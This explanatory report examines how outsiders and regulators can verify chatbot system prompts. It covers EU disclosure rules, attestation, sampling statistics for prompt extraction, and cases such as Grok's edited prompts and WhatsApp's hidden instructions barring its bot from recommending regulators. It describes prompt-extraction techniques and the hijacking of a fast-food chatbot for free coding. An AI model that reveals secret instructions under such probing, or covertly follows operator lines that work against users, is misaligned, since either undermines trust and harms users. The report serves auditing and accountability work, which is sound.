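The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the one that covers system prompts.

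Of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are not on the list of signatories. Not signing the code doesn't exempt a company from the Act. Chan points out that the Commission expects non-signatories to explain how they comply, for example by comparing their own measures with those in the code.

The safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models, which could cause harm on a large scale. Before releasing one, a signatory writes a Model Report. Measure 7.1 (reproduced in full on artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists what the report must contain. Its fourth point requires the company to specify how it intends the model to operate, including by stating the principles the model should follow, how it should prioritise different principles and instructions, and the topics on which it should refuse,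 and by "providing the system prompt".

The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) entitles the public to much less.

| Information | What the AI Office gets | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Model Report | The full report, with no redactions except those that national security laws require | A summary, if one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, with sensitive material removed |
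| System prompt | The text, as part of the report | Nothing is required |
| How the model fits into the company's products | A detailed description, on request | Nothing is required |
| Changes to the report | The new version and a changelog, within five business days of the company's approval | An updated summary, under the same conditions as the first |

Companies may remove sensitive commercial information from the public summary, and many would put their system prompts in that category. The AI Office assesses whether a company is managing systemic risks properly, rather than whether it is keeping its promises. Suppose Alder, the invented developer that promised political neutrality, signed the code and submitted a prompt with its line favouring the Harbour Party. The office might decide that the line posed no systemic risk, and Measure 7.1 wouldn't require anyone to tell Alder's users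 about it.

The timing rules also mean that a chatbot could be in use for three weeks before the office sees its prompt. A company acting in good faith can deliver the report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version first, and the interim version doesn't have to include anything from Measure 7.1.

After that, a company must update the report when something has materially undermined its case that the model's risks are acceptable. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model's capabilities and tendencies haven't changed. A small edit to a prompt might not trigger either rule. The instruction that made Grok 3 ignore sources critical of Elon Musk and Donald Trump lasted six days at most, so it could have been added and removed between two reports.

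The code also defines a system prompt narrowly, as instructions and context that a model receives "before a user interaction begins". Read literally, this leaves out the reminders that Anthropic can insert mid-conversation with Claude. The office might still learn of them by requesting the detailed description of how the model fits into the company's products.

The Commission was due to gain the power on 2 August 2026 to enforce the Act's rules on these models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Its powers include requesting information, demanding access to a model and recalling it.

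### Which prompts are due, and are they in use?

Measure 7.1 refers to "the system prompt" in the singular, but a company can run the same model under a different prompt in each of its products. In his March 2026 policy brief, Chan argues that a signatory owes the AI Office the prompts for all of its own systems that use the model, including its website, mobile apps and API. He reasons that the office needs the prompts to judge the company's safeguards, and that one prompt may contain a safeguard that another lacks. The code also says risk assessment should take account of the software around a model. He doesn't think the measure generally covers prompts written by other companies that build on the model, because the developer can't foresee them.

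This reading is sensible and has some support in the code's definition of a model, which treats versions with different tools or safeguards as versions of the same model. But a signatory could reply that the drafters would have written "prompts" if they had wanted every prompt. Chan's brief has not been formally peer reviewed and is not legal advice. If the AI Office disagreed with him, it could still request the other prompts under the rule about product descriptions.

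Chan suggests that regulators check the prompts companies submit by comparing them with extracted ones, such as those in Pliny's collection. He also suggests asking companies whether their submitted prompts are up to date and requesting documents on how they prevent unauthorised changes. None of these checks is official procedure.

A mismatch between an extracted prompt and the one a company submitted can't prove that the company submitted the wrong text, because the extraction may come from a different prompt variant or be partly invented. *the name is not the model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a model that sometimes justified its refusals by citing a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" directive that wasn't in the logged prompt. The model cited the rule in about one in ten refusals when requests reached it by one route, and never when they went by another. The author couldn't tell whether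 the model had made the rule up or software along the first route had added it. A regulator who relied on the model's explanation might have accused a company of hiding a rule that didn't exist.

Suppose, for illustration, that companies submit 100 prompts, of which five are not in use, and that extractions conflict with four of those five. Extractions also conflict with 19 of the 95 honest submissions, for the innocent reasons above. Only four of the 23 inconsistencies, or 17%, would then involve a prompt that was not in use. The office could therefore justify writing to the company about each inconsistency, but not accusing it on that basis alone. If the person who extracted the text recorded the time, product and type of account, the company could look up what it had sent to the model in that conversation.

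A match between an extracted prompt and one submitted confidentially to the AI Office would be stronger evidence than a match with a published prompt. When Grok returns text that matches xAI's GitHub files, it may have found those files on the web. Neither a model nor a forger could find a prompt that only the developer and the AI Office have seen. If a long extraction matched a confidential submission word for word, the office could be fairly sure that the extraction was accurate and that the company was using the text in at least that chat.

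### The US procurement route

A July 2025 executive order requires the language models that US federal agencies buy to be truthful when users want facts or analysis and "transparent about ideological judgments", as Chan explains in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*. Later guidance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget gives examples of information agencies can request from vendors, including "Actions undertaken that would impact the factuality and grounding of LLM outputs".

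Chan thinks a vendor's processes for keeping its model truthful could plausibly count as such actions. An instruction to present one party's tax plan as the responsible one would seem to count too, because it could distort factual answers. But that example doesn't mention system prompts, so an agency that wants the text of one would be wise to ask for it explicitly.

The executive order and the budget office's guidance were both current policy when Chan described them. A president can revoke the order, and the office can revise its guidance, so vendors and auditors should check the current status of both before relying on them.

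This route covers less than the European one because the two documents address only truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The information goes to the agency buying the system. A vendor may write a separate prompt for government customers, so an agency could receive an accurate, neutral text and learn nothing about the consumer app.

### Does the disclosed system match the one in use?

Even when a company discloses its prompt honestly, outsiders need a way to check that the chatbot people use runs on that prompt. Safety tests raise the same problem, because a company may serve a different version of a system from the one it tested. Auditors call the missing evidence a chain of custody, the legal term for the record showing that an item in court is the one the police collected.

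*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a 2026 study from the machine-learning conference ICML, looked for this link in the public documentation of seven model developers and six hosting providers. None of the 13 met the full standard, which requires a provider to identify the exact version it tested, show API users which version is answering them, and explain which changes in behaviour would lead it to test again or narrow its earlier safety claims.

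The researchers also ran four small tests of deployed models. They found, for example, that answers varied with the language of the request and that DeepSeek V3 behaved differently depending on the endpoint used to access it. In another test, they repeated requests over 30 days, with settings meant to remove randomness, to look for changes. No provider tied its live system to a tested version, so they couldn't attribute the variation to a particular cause, such as a new system prompt, a filter or a change in the model.

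In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found much the same in a separate review of nine developers and seven hosts. The table shows their results for the developers.

| What the developer provides | Number of developers |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated model names in the API | 9 of 9 |
| Safety test results with figures | 7 of 9 |
| The exact API version that it tested | 1 of 9 |
| A public way to check that the live system is the one it tested | 0 of 9 |
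| The exact version behind its consumer chatbot | 0 of 7 |

Anthropic was the only developer that named the version it had tested, and it did so only partially. OpenAI's 40-page safety report on GPT-5 uses general names such as "gpt-5-thinking", while the API offers dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", so a reader can't match the two. A stable name can also hide changes. DeepSeek kept the API name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases.

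One researcher did the scoring, although a co-author then audited the evidence. The scores measure only what developers disclose publicly, so a company with excellent internal records could score badly. Still, the zero in the fourth row is hard to dismiss, because the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples. Even when an API reports an exact version, users have to trust the provider that it is correct.

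Other disclosures are difficult to check simply because developers release too little information with them. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims from the public documents of 12 model creators and could directly verify only 21% of them from the information released with the claims.

Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring developers to log any change to a system prompt, filter or routing rule within a fixed period, even if the model stays the same. This would close most of the gap in the EU's update rules. But the log would be reliable only if the developer was honest and knew about the change. Under such a rule, xAI might still not have logged the old instructions that a code update added to Grok's prompt in July 2025, because it apparently didn't know they were there.

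Outsiders can test a live system for changes, but a determined provider could probably fool them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) considers companies that might charge for one model and secretly serve a cheaper one. Its conference version concludes that software-only methods of catching them are "fundamentally unreliable". Tests on a model's answers need many queries and miss subtle substitutions, and random variation between runs complicates tests on the probabilities it assigns to each token. A system prompt edit that affects answers on only one subject could be just as hard to detect. Contracts are also an obstacle, since six of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall reviewed have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way.

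### How attestation works

Attestation would let outsiders check the prompt without taking the developer's word for it. It relies on a server processor that can produce a signed statement of which software and text it has loaded. Chan suggests that developers could use this to show that their production prompt matches the published one. If Alder did so, the check would work roughly like this:

1. Alder publishes its system prompt and the code that runs its server. Anyone can turn these files into a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single character changes.
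2. When the server starts, a protected part of the processor computes a hash of the software and prompt it has loaded. This hash is called the measurement.
3. The processor signs the measurement with a secret key that is unique to the chip. The signed statement includes a random number that the user's device has just sent, so Alder can't reuse an old statement. It also includes the key for the user's encrypted connection, so Alder can't show her a statement from one server while connecting her to another.
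4. The user's device checks the signature against the chip maker's records, then compares the measurement with the hash of the published files. If they match, the server loaded what Alder published.

The comparison is exact. Deleting "not" from "The assistant must not recommend the Harbour Party's tax plan" would barely change the similarity score that JustAsk uses, but would produce an entirely different hash. The check doesn't rely on text extracted from the model, so hallucinated text can't affect it.

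Attestation covers only what the processor measures. If it measures only Alder's template, an employee could still put a partisan sentence into the EXTRA_GUIDANCE variable without changing the hash. Alder could prevent this by also attesting the program that fills in the template and making that program accept only a date and a user's name. Alternatively, it could attest the assembled prompt for each conversation and show the user the text. Code that runs before or after the measured part leaves the same gap. Attestation would have exposed xAI's deprecated instructions in July 2025 only if the measurement had included the code that added them or the text it produced.

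A developer could also use a hash without publishing its prompt. Suppose Alder gave the prompt to the AI Office in confidence and the office published only the hash. Users' devices could then confirm that the server was running the text the office had seen. An auditor with an extracted prompt could hash it too, and a match would prove that the extraction was perfect. She would learn very little from a mismatch, because one extra space is enough to cause it.

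### What attestation proves, and what it costs

To accept a valid statement as proof that the measured text is authentic, the user has to trust the chip maker and assume that nobody has broken the hardware's protection or found a flaw in the attested software. Somebody also has to read that software, because the hash would match even if the published code contained a hidden way to add instructions.

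The statement covers only one server at one time, so Alder might send other users to servers that don't produce statements. If every user's app connected only to servers that produced a valid statement, the check would cover everyone who used the app. People using Alder's model through another company's product would still need a separate check.

Attestation can't establish a prompt's effect or a conflict with the developer's published rules, since training can still bias a model with a flawless prompt. Including the weights in the measurement would show that the model was unchanged since yesterday, or since a laboratory tested it, but not that it was neutral.

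Chan says that attestation might slow a system down, but gives no figure. It would also complicate routine work, because every edit to the prompt changes the hash, and the developer has to publish the new version before users' devices will accept it. With attestation in place, OpenAI would have had to publish the new text, or at least its hash, when it rewrote ChatGPT's prompt late on a Sunday night to limit its flattery. Auditors would then have a dated record of each change.

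Cryptographic proofs are another way to check a provider. They show mathematically that a particular model produced an answer, but they are much slower. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that existing systems can take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. Jois, Kayman and Ozdemir propose a faster method that checks only a sample of the model's internal calculations, on the principle that models that behave differently also calculate differently. It cuts the time to milliseconds, but the guarantee is statistical. They tested it on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, a small language model by current standards. A proof of this kind could reveal something about a system prompt only if it also covered the text that went into the model.

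Abraham and Bucknall reviewed nine developers in 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and found that none offered a public way to verify the weights, system prompt and filters behind an answer. Chan describes this kind of attestation as something a developer might announce for the future.

The closest thing Abraham and Bucknall found was at Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models. Replicate identifies each deployed version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator can record the hash and return to that version later. This shows that exact version labels are practical in a commercial service. However, a label from the host is weaker than a signed statement from the hardware, because the user still has to trust Replicate to run the version it names.

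### Can verification make accountability worse?

Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) warn in *Don't Trust the Process* that technical verification can lead people to trust AI companies more than they should. Researchers have to simplify a question about governance before a computer can check it, and the paper argues that existing methods rely on shared assumptions nobody has properly examined. Dishonest companies can exploit the gap between the simplified question and the real one.

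The public wants to know whether Alder's assistant is politically neutral, but attestation can show only whether the server loaded a certain text. Alder could easily attest a prompt containing the sentence "Treat every party fairly", advertise its assistant as "cryptographically verified", and let customers assume that somebody had verified its neutrality. A journalist who would otherwise have tested the assistant's answers might decide there was no need. Users could then be worse off than if Alder had disclosed nothing, because any bias would remain and fewer people would be looking for it.

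This is a serious objection to how companies might advertise attestation, but a weaker one to attestation itself. Paris and colleagues still support verification, but want the field to combine technical and non-technical checks. Their warning also matters less when a company makes promises about a chatbot's instructions than when it makes promises about its answers, because attestation checks the instructions directly. A label reading "This server is using the prompt published on 3 October" would be much harder to misunderstand than one reading "Verified neutral".

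## How many extractions are needed, and from whom

No major developer offers attestation yet, so outsiders who want to know which instructions a chatbot receives have to extract the prompt in some conversations and infer what it contained in others. The table shows the evidence people had for that inference in the main cases from 2025 and 2026.

| Case | Source of the text | Confirmation | Coverage known | Effect tested | Published rule at issue |
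|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3, February 2025 | Users' screenshots and Grok's visible notes | An xAI cofounder confirmed the change | Searches by Grok 3, for six days at most | In a handful of chats | xAI's aim of seeking the truth |
| Grok on X, May 2025 | Grok's own replies | xAI confirmed an edit but not its wording | Start date, from xAI | No controlled test | Seeking the truth |
| Grok on X, July 2025 | xAI's statement | xAI published the lines | The @grok bot, for about 16 hours | By xAI, which released no data | Seeking the truth |
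| GPT-4o, April 2025 | One user's extractions | OpenAI confirmed the edit | Date of the edit, but not which users got it | Not separately from the rollback | The Model Spec's rule against sycophancy |
| Claude 4, May 2025 | One user's extraction | The opening matches the official prompt | Only when the text appeared | No | Anthropic's instruction to own mistakes honestly |
| Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 | An anonymous web page | Long passages match official text | A date, and signs that web search was on | No | None |
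| 41 models, January 2026 | JustAsk | A close match to official text for Grok 4.1 Fast | One month, through one aggregator | No | None |
| 88 products, 2026 audit | Six public collections | Overlap above 70% for 22 prompts | Depends on each collection's notes | No | General principles, not each company's rules |

When we know which users and dates a line applied to, it is mostly because the developer said so afterwards. In these cases, no one outside the company ran a controlled test of how a specific extracted line affected the chatbot. The New York Times ran a controlled test of Grok, but it used prompts that xAI had published.

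An auditor can check a prompt line's effect by testing the model with and without it. Authenticity and coverage depend on how she collects the extractions.

### Deciding what to sample

The claim "Alder's prompt favours the Harbour Party" is too vague to test, because Alder, the invented developer that promised political neutrality, may use many prompts. The auditor should first define the population, meaning all the conversations her conclusion is supposed to cover, by product, model version, account type, country, language, app and dates. For example, she might choose English-language chats on free British accounts, in Alder's iPhone app, with version 3.2 of its model, from 1 to 14 October.

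Every item on that list can matter. In mid-2024, a user who greeted ChatGPT with "Hi" got what looked like its instructions, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT just (accidentally) shared all of its secret rules*. According to the text, the user was on the iOS app, so most of the model's replies should be a sentence or two. Someone who had tested only the website could have correctly reported that there was no such instruction.

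A model's name may not identify its version. According to Google's documentation for its cloud service Vertex AI, quoted by Abraham and Bucknall, the "auto-updated alias" of a Gemini model always points to the latest stable version. An auditor who uses that alias in October and again in November may have tested two different versions. Behavior can also depend on the language of the request, as *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* found for one deployment.

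Account type matters most when a promise concerns a feature that only some people get. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. The ads may appear on the Free and Go plans, but not on Plus, Pro or business accounts, or on accounts identified as belonging to under-18s. OpenAI promises that ads won't change "how ChatGPT works". Nothing suggests that it has put advertising instructions in the prompt, but checking would require extractions from adult accounts on the Free or Go plan, in a region where the ads have started. Someone with only a Plus account couldn't check this, however often they extracted the prompt.

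### Evidence that prompts vary

The 2024 reports about ChatGPT also included a claim that it had several "personalities". A GPT-4o user found that the enabled one was called v2, and ChatGPT said that v1 had been more formal. It also suggested ideas for v3 and v4, which TechRadar called theoretical. Since ChatGPT described versions that nobody had built, it may also have made up its description of v1.

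The label itself is more credible. Dataconomy's *Reddit post claims GPT-5 system prompt leak* (2025) reports that it appeared again in August 2025, in an alleged GPT-5 prompt. OpenAI hadn't confirmed that text, which was posted on GitHub a day before Reddit, so the two postings may come from one extraction. Even if the label is real, a version number doesn't show that OpenAI was serving two versions at once, since v2 may have replaced v1.

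Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the company added a line to Claude Code's system prompt on 16 April 2026, telling the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and most final responses to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had revealed no problem. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April. Extractions made on 15 and 21 April would both lack the line, even if they reproduced the prompt perfectly.

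Two other faults affected Claude Code that spring, on different dates, so users' complaints seemed to describe a general decline. One was a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause, partly because of two unrelated experiments, one of which hid the bug in most command-line sessions, including when staff tested versions meant for the public. Even a company with full access to its own system can fail to reproduce a fault because of an experiment, so an outsider who can't reproduce a suspicious line on her own account shouldn't conclude that somebody made it up.

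Anthropic now plans to introduce riskier prompt changes gradually and to restrict some instructions to the models they were written for. Both precautions are sensible, but they will increase the number of prompt variants in use at once.

Companies also run experiments on small groups of accounts. *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?* (Willison, 2026) describes the confusion over an Anthropic test that affected 2% of new signups. The test concerned what a subscription included, but a company could test a prompt the same way. ramoz (2026) complained about one such experiment in *Please do not A/B test my workflow*, and a commenter replied that AI already had a massive problem with reproducibility.

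### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose the auditor runs 60 extractions and none contains the Harbour line. If a share *s* of sessions has the line, and extraction always recovers it, the chance that *n* independent sessions all miss it is (1 − *s*)*ⁿ*. She can find the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with her result by setting this chance to 5% and solving for *s*:

*s* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

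If none of 60 extractions contains the line, the 95% upper bound on the share of sessions that include it is 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of sessions gives nearly the same figure. Alder could therefore still be serving the line in about one session in 20, or about 100,000 conversations a day if its assistant has two million.

The same formula gives the number of sessions she needs for a 95% chance of finding a variant at least once. If extraction recovers the line only 80% of the time, she should replace *s* with 0.8*s*.

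| Share of sessions with the line | Sessions needed if extraction always works | Sessions needed if it works 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 |
| 5% | 59 | 74 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 |

These numbers apply to a search for something rare. Checking a claim that every user gets the line takes far fewer extractions. If the claim is true and the recovery rate is 80%, three independent sessions have a 99% chance of producing the line at least once. If none does, that is strong evidence against the claim, though the line could still exist in a variant that reaches fewer people.

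An auditor also has to sample on the right days, because even 300 extractions in one afternoon give a precise answer only about that afternoon. Claude Code's length limit was in force for about four days. An auditor who extracted the prompt every seven days would have had a 57% chance (4/7) of catching it, and one who did so once a month would have had a 13% chance. The deprecated instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts were active for about 16 hours, so even a daily check would have had a one in three chance of missing them.

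### Why accounts matter more than sessions

This arithmetic assumes that each session is an independent draw. Companies often assign each account to one variant of an experiment and keep it there, so that the product doesn't change from one chat to the next. In that case, an auditor who runs 20 sessions on each of five accounts has 100 transcripts but only five independent observations, because every session on an account shows the same variant.

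One hundred independent clean sessions would put the upper bound at about 3%, but five clean accounts put it at 45%, so Alder could be serving the line to nearly half its users.

Assignment may also fall between these extremes. Survey statisticians handle this with an effective sample size, *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the total number of sessions, *m* is the number on each account, and *ρ* measures how much more alike two sessions on one account are than two on different accounts. If *ρ* is 0, the 100 sessions count in full. If it is 1, they count as 100/20, or five. If it is 0.5, they count as between nine and ten. The auditor will rarely know *ρ* in advance, so counting accounts is safest.

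Repeated sessions on an account are still useful, because an extraction can fail. If each attempt has an independent 80% chance of recovering the line, two attempts have a 96% chance. To have a 95% chance of finding a variant given to 1% of accounts, a researcher would need 373 accounts with one session each or 311 with two. The second session is worthwhile if accounts are harder to get than sessions, as they usually are.

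Few auditors can open 300 accounts. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes "sock puppet" audits, in which software impersonates many users of a platform. Auditors could also recruit volunteers who already have accounts. Volunteers would bring a natural mix of countries, plans and devices, whereas 300 accounts opened from one office might all receive the same treatment.

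New and existing accounts can also belong to different populations. Anthropic's test on new signups, for example, excluded existing customers. An auditor who used only new accounts could have found a variant that hardly any users had, and long-standing volunteers could not have found it at all. A sample should include both kinds of account and report their results separately.

### Control runs

In a control run, the auditor sends the same extraction requests to the same model, but with a prompt she knows. The run measures false recovery, when the model produces a line that wasn't in the prompt, and omission, when it leaves out or changes a line that was. She should include four conditions.

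| What the model receives | What the run measures |
|---|---|
| No system prompt | How often the model invents a prompt, and whether the disputed line appears in it |
| A realistic prompt without the line | How often the model adds the line to genuine instructions |
| The same prompt with the line | How often extraction recovers it, omits it or rewords it |
| The same prompt with the line's meaning reversed | Whether "must not" comes back as "must" |

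The prompts she writes should resemble the one she is investigating. They should be as long as the extracted prompt, since a line may be harder to recover from 5,000 words than from 100, and they should include a secrecy rule if it has one. She should also plant a few harmless details that nobody could guess.

An audit also needs many control runs, in which the prompt doesn't contain the line. If the line never appears in 60 of these runs, the false-recovery rate could still be almost 5%. If it never appears in 300, the upper bound falls to about 1%. In the earlier example, the auditor's confidence rose from 10% to 64%. Reducing the false-recovery rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 90%.

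These runs normally have to go through the API, so the rates are only estimates for the app. For the run with no system prompt, she should also check the API's count of input tokens, in case the developer adds its own text to requests.

### Deciding in advance what counts

Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, such as that Alder has kept its promise, and decides beforehand how much contrary evidence would overturn it. They compare this with the burden of proof in law and contrast it with New York City's rules for auditing hiring software, which require enough data to be "statistically significant" but leave key elements of that requirement undefined.

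Suppose the control runs give a false-recovery rate of 5% for the Harbour line. In 60 sessions on 60 accounts, the auditor should expect about three recoveries even if the line doesn't exist. Seven or more would happen by chance only about 3% of the time, so she might set her threshold at seven. The threshold wouldn't be credible if she set it after seeing six recoveries.

A threshold like this works for a common line but not for a rare variant. If Alder serves the line to one account in 60, the single genuine recovery will look the same as the three false ones. She can separate them by running ten new sessions on each account that produced the line. An invented line should appear about as often on those accounts as on any other. If one account returns the line in eight sessions out of ten while the rest stay near 5%, that account is probably receiving different text. Saved memories and custom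 instructions must be off, since they could produce the same pattern.

Cen and Alur favour black-box access as the minimum for any audit, meaning that the auditor can send requests and see the answers but can't look inside the system. They write that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. If a chatbot has several prompts, though, a result is faithful only to the variant that the auditor's account received. They accept that black-box evidence can't reveal developers' intentions. Even perfect sampling of the Harbour line wouldn't show whether Alder's management had approved the line.

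### Replication and updates

A second team should repeat the extraction before seeing the first team's text, using its own accounts and wording. Neither team should mention the disputed subject, because doing so might suggest the line to the model. Each extraction should start in a new chat with memory switched off.

With web search on, the chatbot may find a posted copy of the prompt, but turning search off may change which variant of the prompt it uses. If the claim is about chats with search on, the teams should finish their extractions before anyone publishes the prompt.

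The teams should compare the disputed line word for word. If one team's version has "may present" and the other's has "must present", neither is safe to quote. A missing comma matters less, but they should still record it. Agreement between the teams doesn't replace the control runs, because the model could give both teams the same made-up text.

An update can make any of these results obsolete. *RADE* (2026), a paper on running language-model systems safely, recommends testing each new version on a fixed set of requests and on a fresh set. It measures drift between consecutive versions as

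*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

where *g*ₜ(*x*) is the type of outcome that version *t* gives for request *x*, such as answering or declining to answer. If 12 of 400 requests get a different type of outcome after an update, the drift is 3%.

*RADE* says that drift isn't a fault in itself, since the update may have improved the system, and that the statistic misses changes in an answer's content. If Alder's assistant used to compare both parties' tax plans and now praises Harbour's, the drift is zero because the assistant answered both times. An auditor would also have to grade the answers to detect this change.

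She also needs to know how much the results vary when nothing has changed. Wang and colleagues' repeated API runs disagreed 2.8% of the time without any update, so a 3% drift on a test that variable would not be evidence of a change. She should first run the fixed set twice on one version to get a baseline rate of disagreement, and treat a clear rise above it as a reason to extract the prompt again.

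### The fast-food chatbots

Two disputes from 2026 show how little an image can prove without any of this. Both concern what a chatbot did rather than its system prompt, but a screenshot of an extracted prompt has the same weaknesses.

In March, a LinkedIn post appeared to show Pepper, Chipotle's customer-service chatbot, answering coding questions. CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) treated the incident as real and reported that Chipotle had fixed the problem. But Chipotle spokeswoman Sally Evans said the post "was Photoshopped" and that Pepper didn't use generative AI and couldn't write code, according to CIO's *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026). She didn't answer follow-up questions about what Pepper did use or why Chipotle believed the image was fake, and the apparent original poster didn't reply to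 CIO.

Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* later described Pepper's coding ability as real, which is hard to reconcile with the denial. Gizmodo reported that one developer had worked out how to reach the system behind Pepper directly, that another had connected it to a coding tool, and that Chipotle had then changed its product to prevent this. Software that anyone can run is far better evidence than a screenshot, but Gizmodo doesn't mention running it, and Chipotle's change would have stopped later visitors from trying. Pepper may also have been able to write code even if the famous screenshot was fake.

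The McDonald's story spread in much the same way. Posts claimed that the chain's virtual assistant would debug Python code, and they drew 1.6 million views, according to a summary by Grok. But Fast Company reported that the images and videos on Instagram all used the same picture as proof, so the posts may amount to a single piece of evidence. An unnamed source told the magazine that an internal investigation had found no evidence of the exploit and that the images were believed to be fraudulent. Outsiders cannot easily check either the investigation or the picture.

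CIO tested social media claims that Amazon's shopping chatbot would write code or provide a recipe for spaghetti bolognese, and reproduced the behaviour. A single successful attempt doesn't show how often the chatbot does this, but it removes the suspicion that the posts were faked.

### What the record must hold

If the chatbot changes, an auditor can't repeat her extraction, and her record may be the only evidence left. It should let a stranger see exactly what she did, and let the developer find the same conversations in its own logs. For each attempt it should include:

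- the full transcript as raw text, with everything the user typed or uploaded and any visible notes or tool calls
- the date, time and time zone, along with the country, language, app version and type of account
- the model name shown in the product, and the dated version if there is one
- the settings for memory, custom instructions, web search and reasoning, and for randomness in API runs
- the outcome, including refusals, failed extractions and texts that contradict one another.

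The same file should include the control runs, the threshold she chose, and the date she chose it. If she leaves anything out of the analysis, she should say what and why. New York's hiring rules similarly let auditors exclude data from certain periods but require them to disclose that choice.

Failed attempts are easily left out of the record, and omitting them does the most damage. Suppose that 200 people each try once to extract Alder's prompt, and that the model invents the Harbour line 5% of the time. About ten people will get the line. If only those ten post their results, readers will see that ten strangers independently found the same sentence, and will probably believe it is in the prompt. If the other 190 attempts were also on record, readers would see that the line turns up no more often than in the control runs. Public collections of leaked prompts generally keep only the successes,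 so they don't allow this check.

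## Publishing extracted prompts: methods, notice and legal risk

Some maintainers of public prompt collections keep their extraction methods secret. A developer who learns which requests reveal the system prompt can train the model to refuse them, or add a filter that blocks the answer. The maintainer may then miss every later version of the prompt. Secrecy helps maintainers continue collecting prompts, but it also prevents others from repeating their work.

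An auditor faces the same conflict, and secrecy is a bigger problem for her. If she asked the assistant made by Alder, the invented developer that promised political neutrality, for its instructions about the Harbour Party and it returned a partisan line, her question may have suggested that line. If she keeps the question secret, readers can't judge whether it did, or run their own controls to measure the false-recovery rate.

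### What each way of publishing costs

| Choice | Advantage | Cost to the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the text and method at once | Anyone can try to repeat the extraction | The developer may change the prompt or block the method within hours, and chatbots with web search may find the posted text |
| Publish the text, but share the method only with a second team or a regulator | The method is likely to work for longer, and somebody independent has checked it | The public has to trust whoever did the checking |
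| Delay publishing both | The auditor has time for replication and control runs | The prompt may have changed by the time readers try to repeat the extraction |
| Publish the text and never share the method | The method is likely to work for longer | Nobody can check whether the questions produced the answer |

A maintainer needs an extraction method that will keep working on future models. An auditor who accuses Alder needs people to believe her findings about the current ones, so she should usually publish her method eventually, even if Alder then blocks it. Before she publishes, a second team should repeat the extraction in confidence. A regulator could also repeat it, and the EU's AI Office may already have a prompt from the developer to compare with the one she extracted.

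If the auditor extracts the line in March but doesn't publish it until May, Alder could claim that she wrote it herself in April. She can guard against this by posting a hash of her full record in March and releasing the record later. The record should include a long random string, so that nobody can work out a short text by hashing guesses. A matching hash proves that she had the file in March and hasn't altered it since, but not that a chatbot produced its contents.

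### Hidden notes on WhatsApp's help pages

In October 2026 Redact, a company that helps people delete their personal data, found a chatbot's instructions without questioning the chatbot. *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator*, by Redact's founder (Saltman, 2026), explains that the company noticed hidden text in WhatsApp's help pages on 8 October and then read all 545 pages that the help centre links to. It found 102 blocks of text, across 80 of those pages, that browsers received but never displayed. *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the text sat near a page element named "HelpContentGalaxyLLMInclude", in which LLM stands for large language model.

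Redact only read the pages' source code, so it could publish its method in full. Confabulation isn't a concern, because no model generated the text for Redact. The Internet Archive has a copy of the account-deletion page from 9 October with the hidden text and one from 18 October without it. RBC-Ukraine reported that journalists had found the text in archived copies from 9 October. WhatsApp, which Meta owns, told WIRED that the text was meant for its support chatbot and had appeared in the pages because of a bug. Redact has a commercial interest in stories about how hard it is to delete an account, but anyone can check its quotations against the archived pages.

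Most of the notes were harmless, and some protected users. TecnoAndroid's *WhatsApp, il chatbot di supporto aveva 102 istruzioni nascoste* mentions one note against suggesting that a child lie about their age, and another against telling a scam victim to delete messages that could be evidence.

One of the two more troubling notes concerned people who want to delete their account but have lost their phone or number, which WhatsApp requires for deletion. The chatbot was to explain that WhatsApp deletes deactivated accounts after 30 days and inactive ones after 120 days, or 365 in the United States. The note also included the instruction "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority."

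The other note applied when a user mentioned a lawyer, a court or legal action. It told the chatbot to recommend a qualified legal professional, but not to cite WhatsApp's terms or privacy policy. It also barred the chatbot from mentioning privacy laws such as the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, "including when a user raises them directly".

### Did the notes conflict with WhatsApp's privacy policy?

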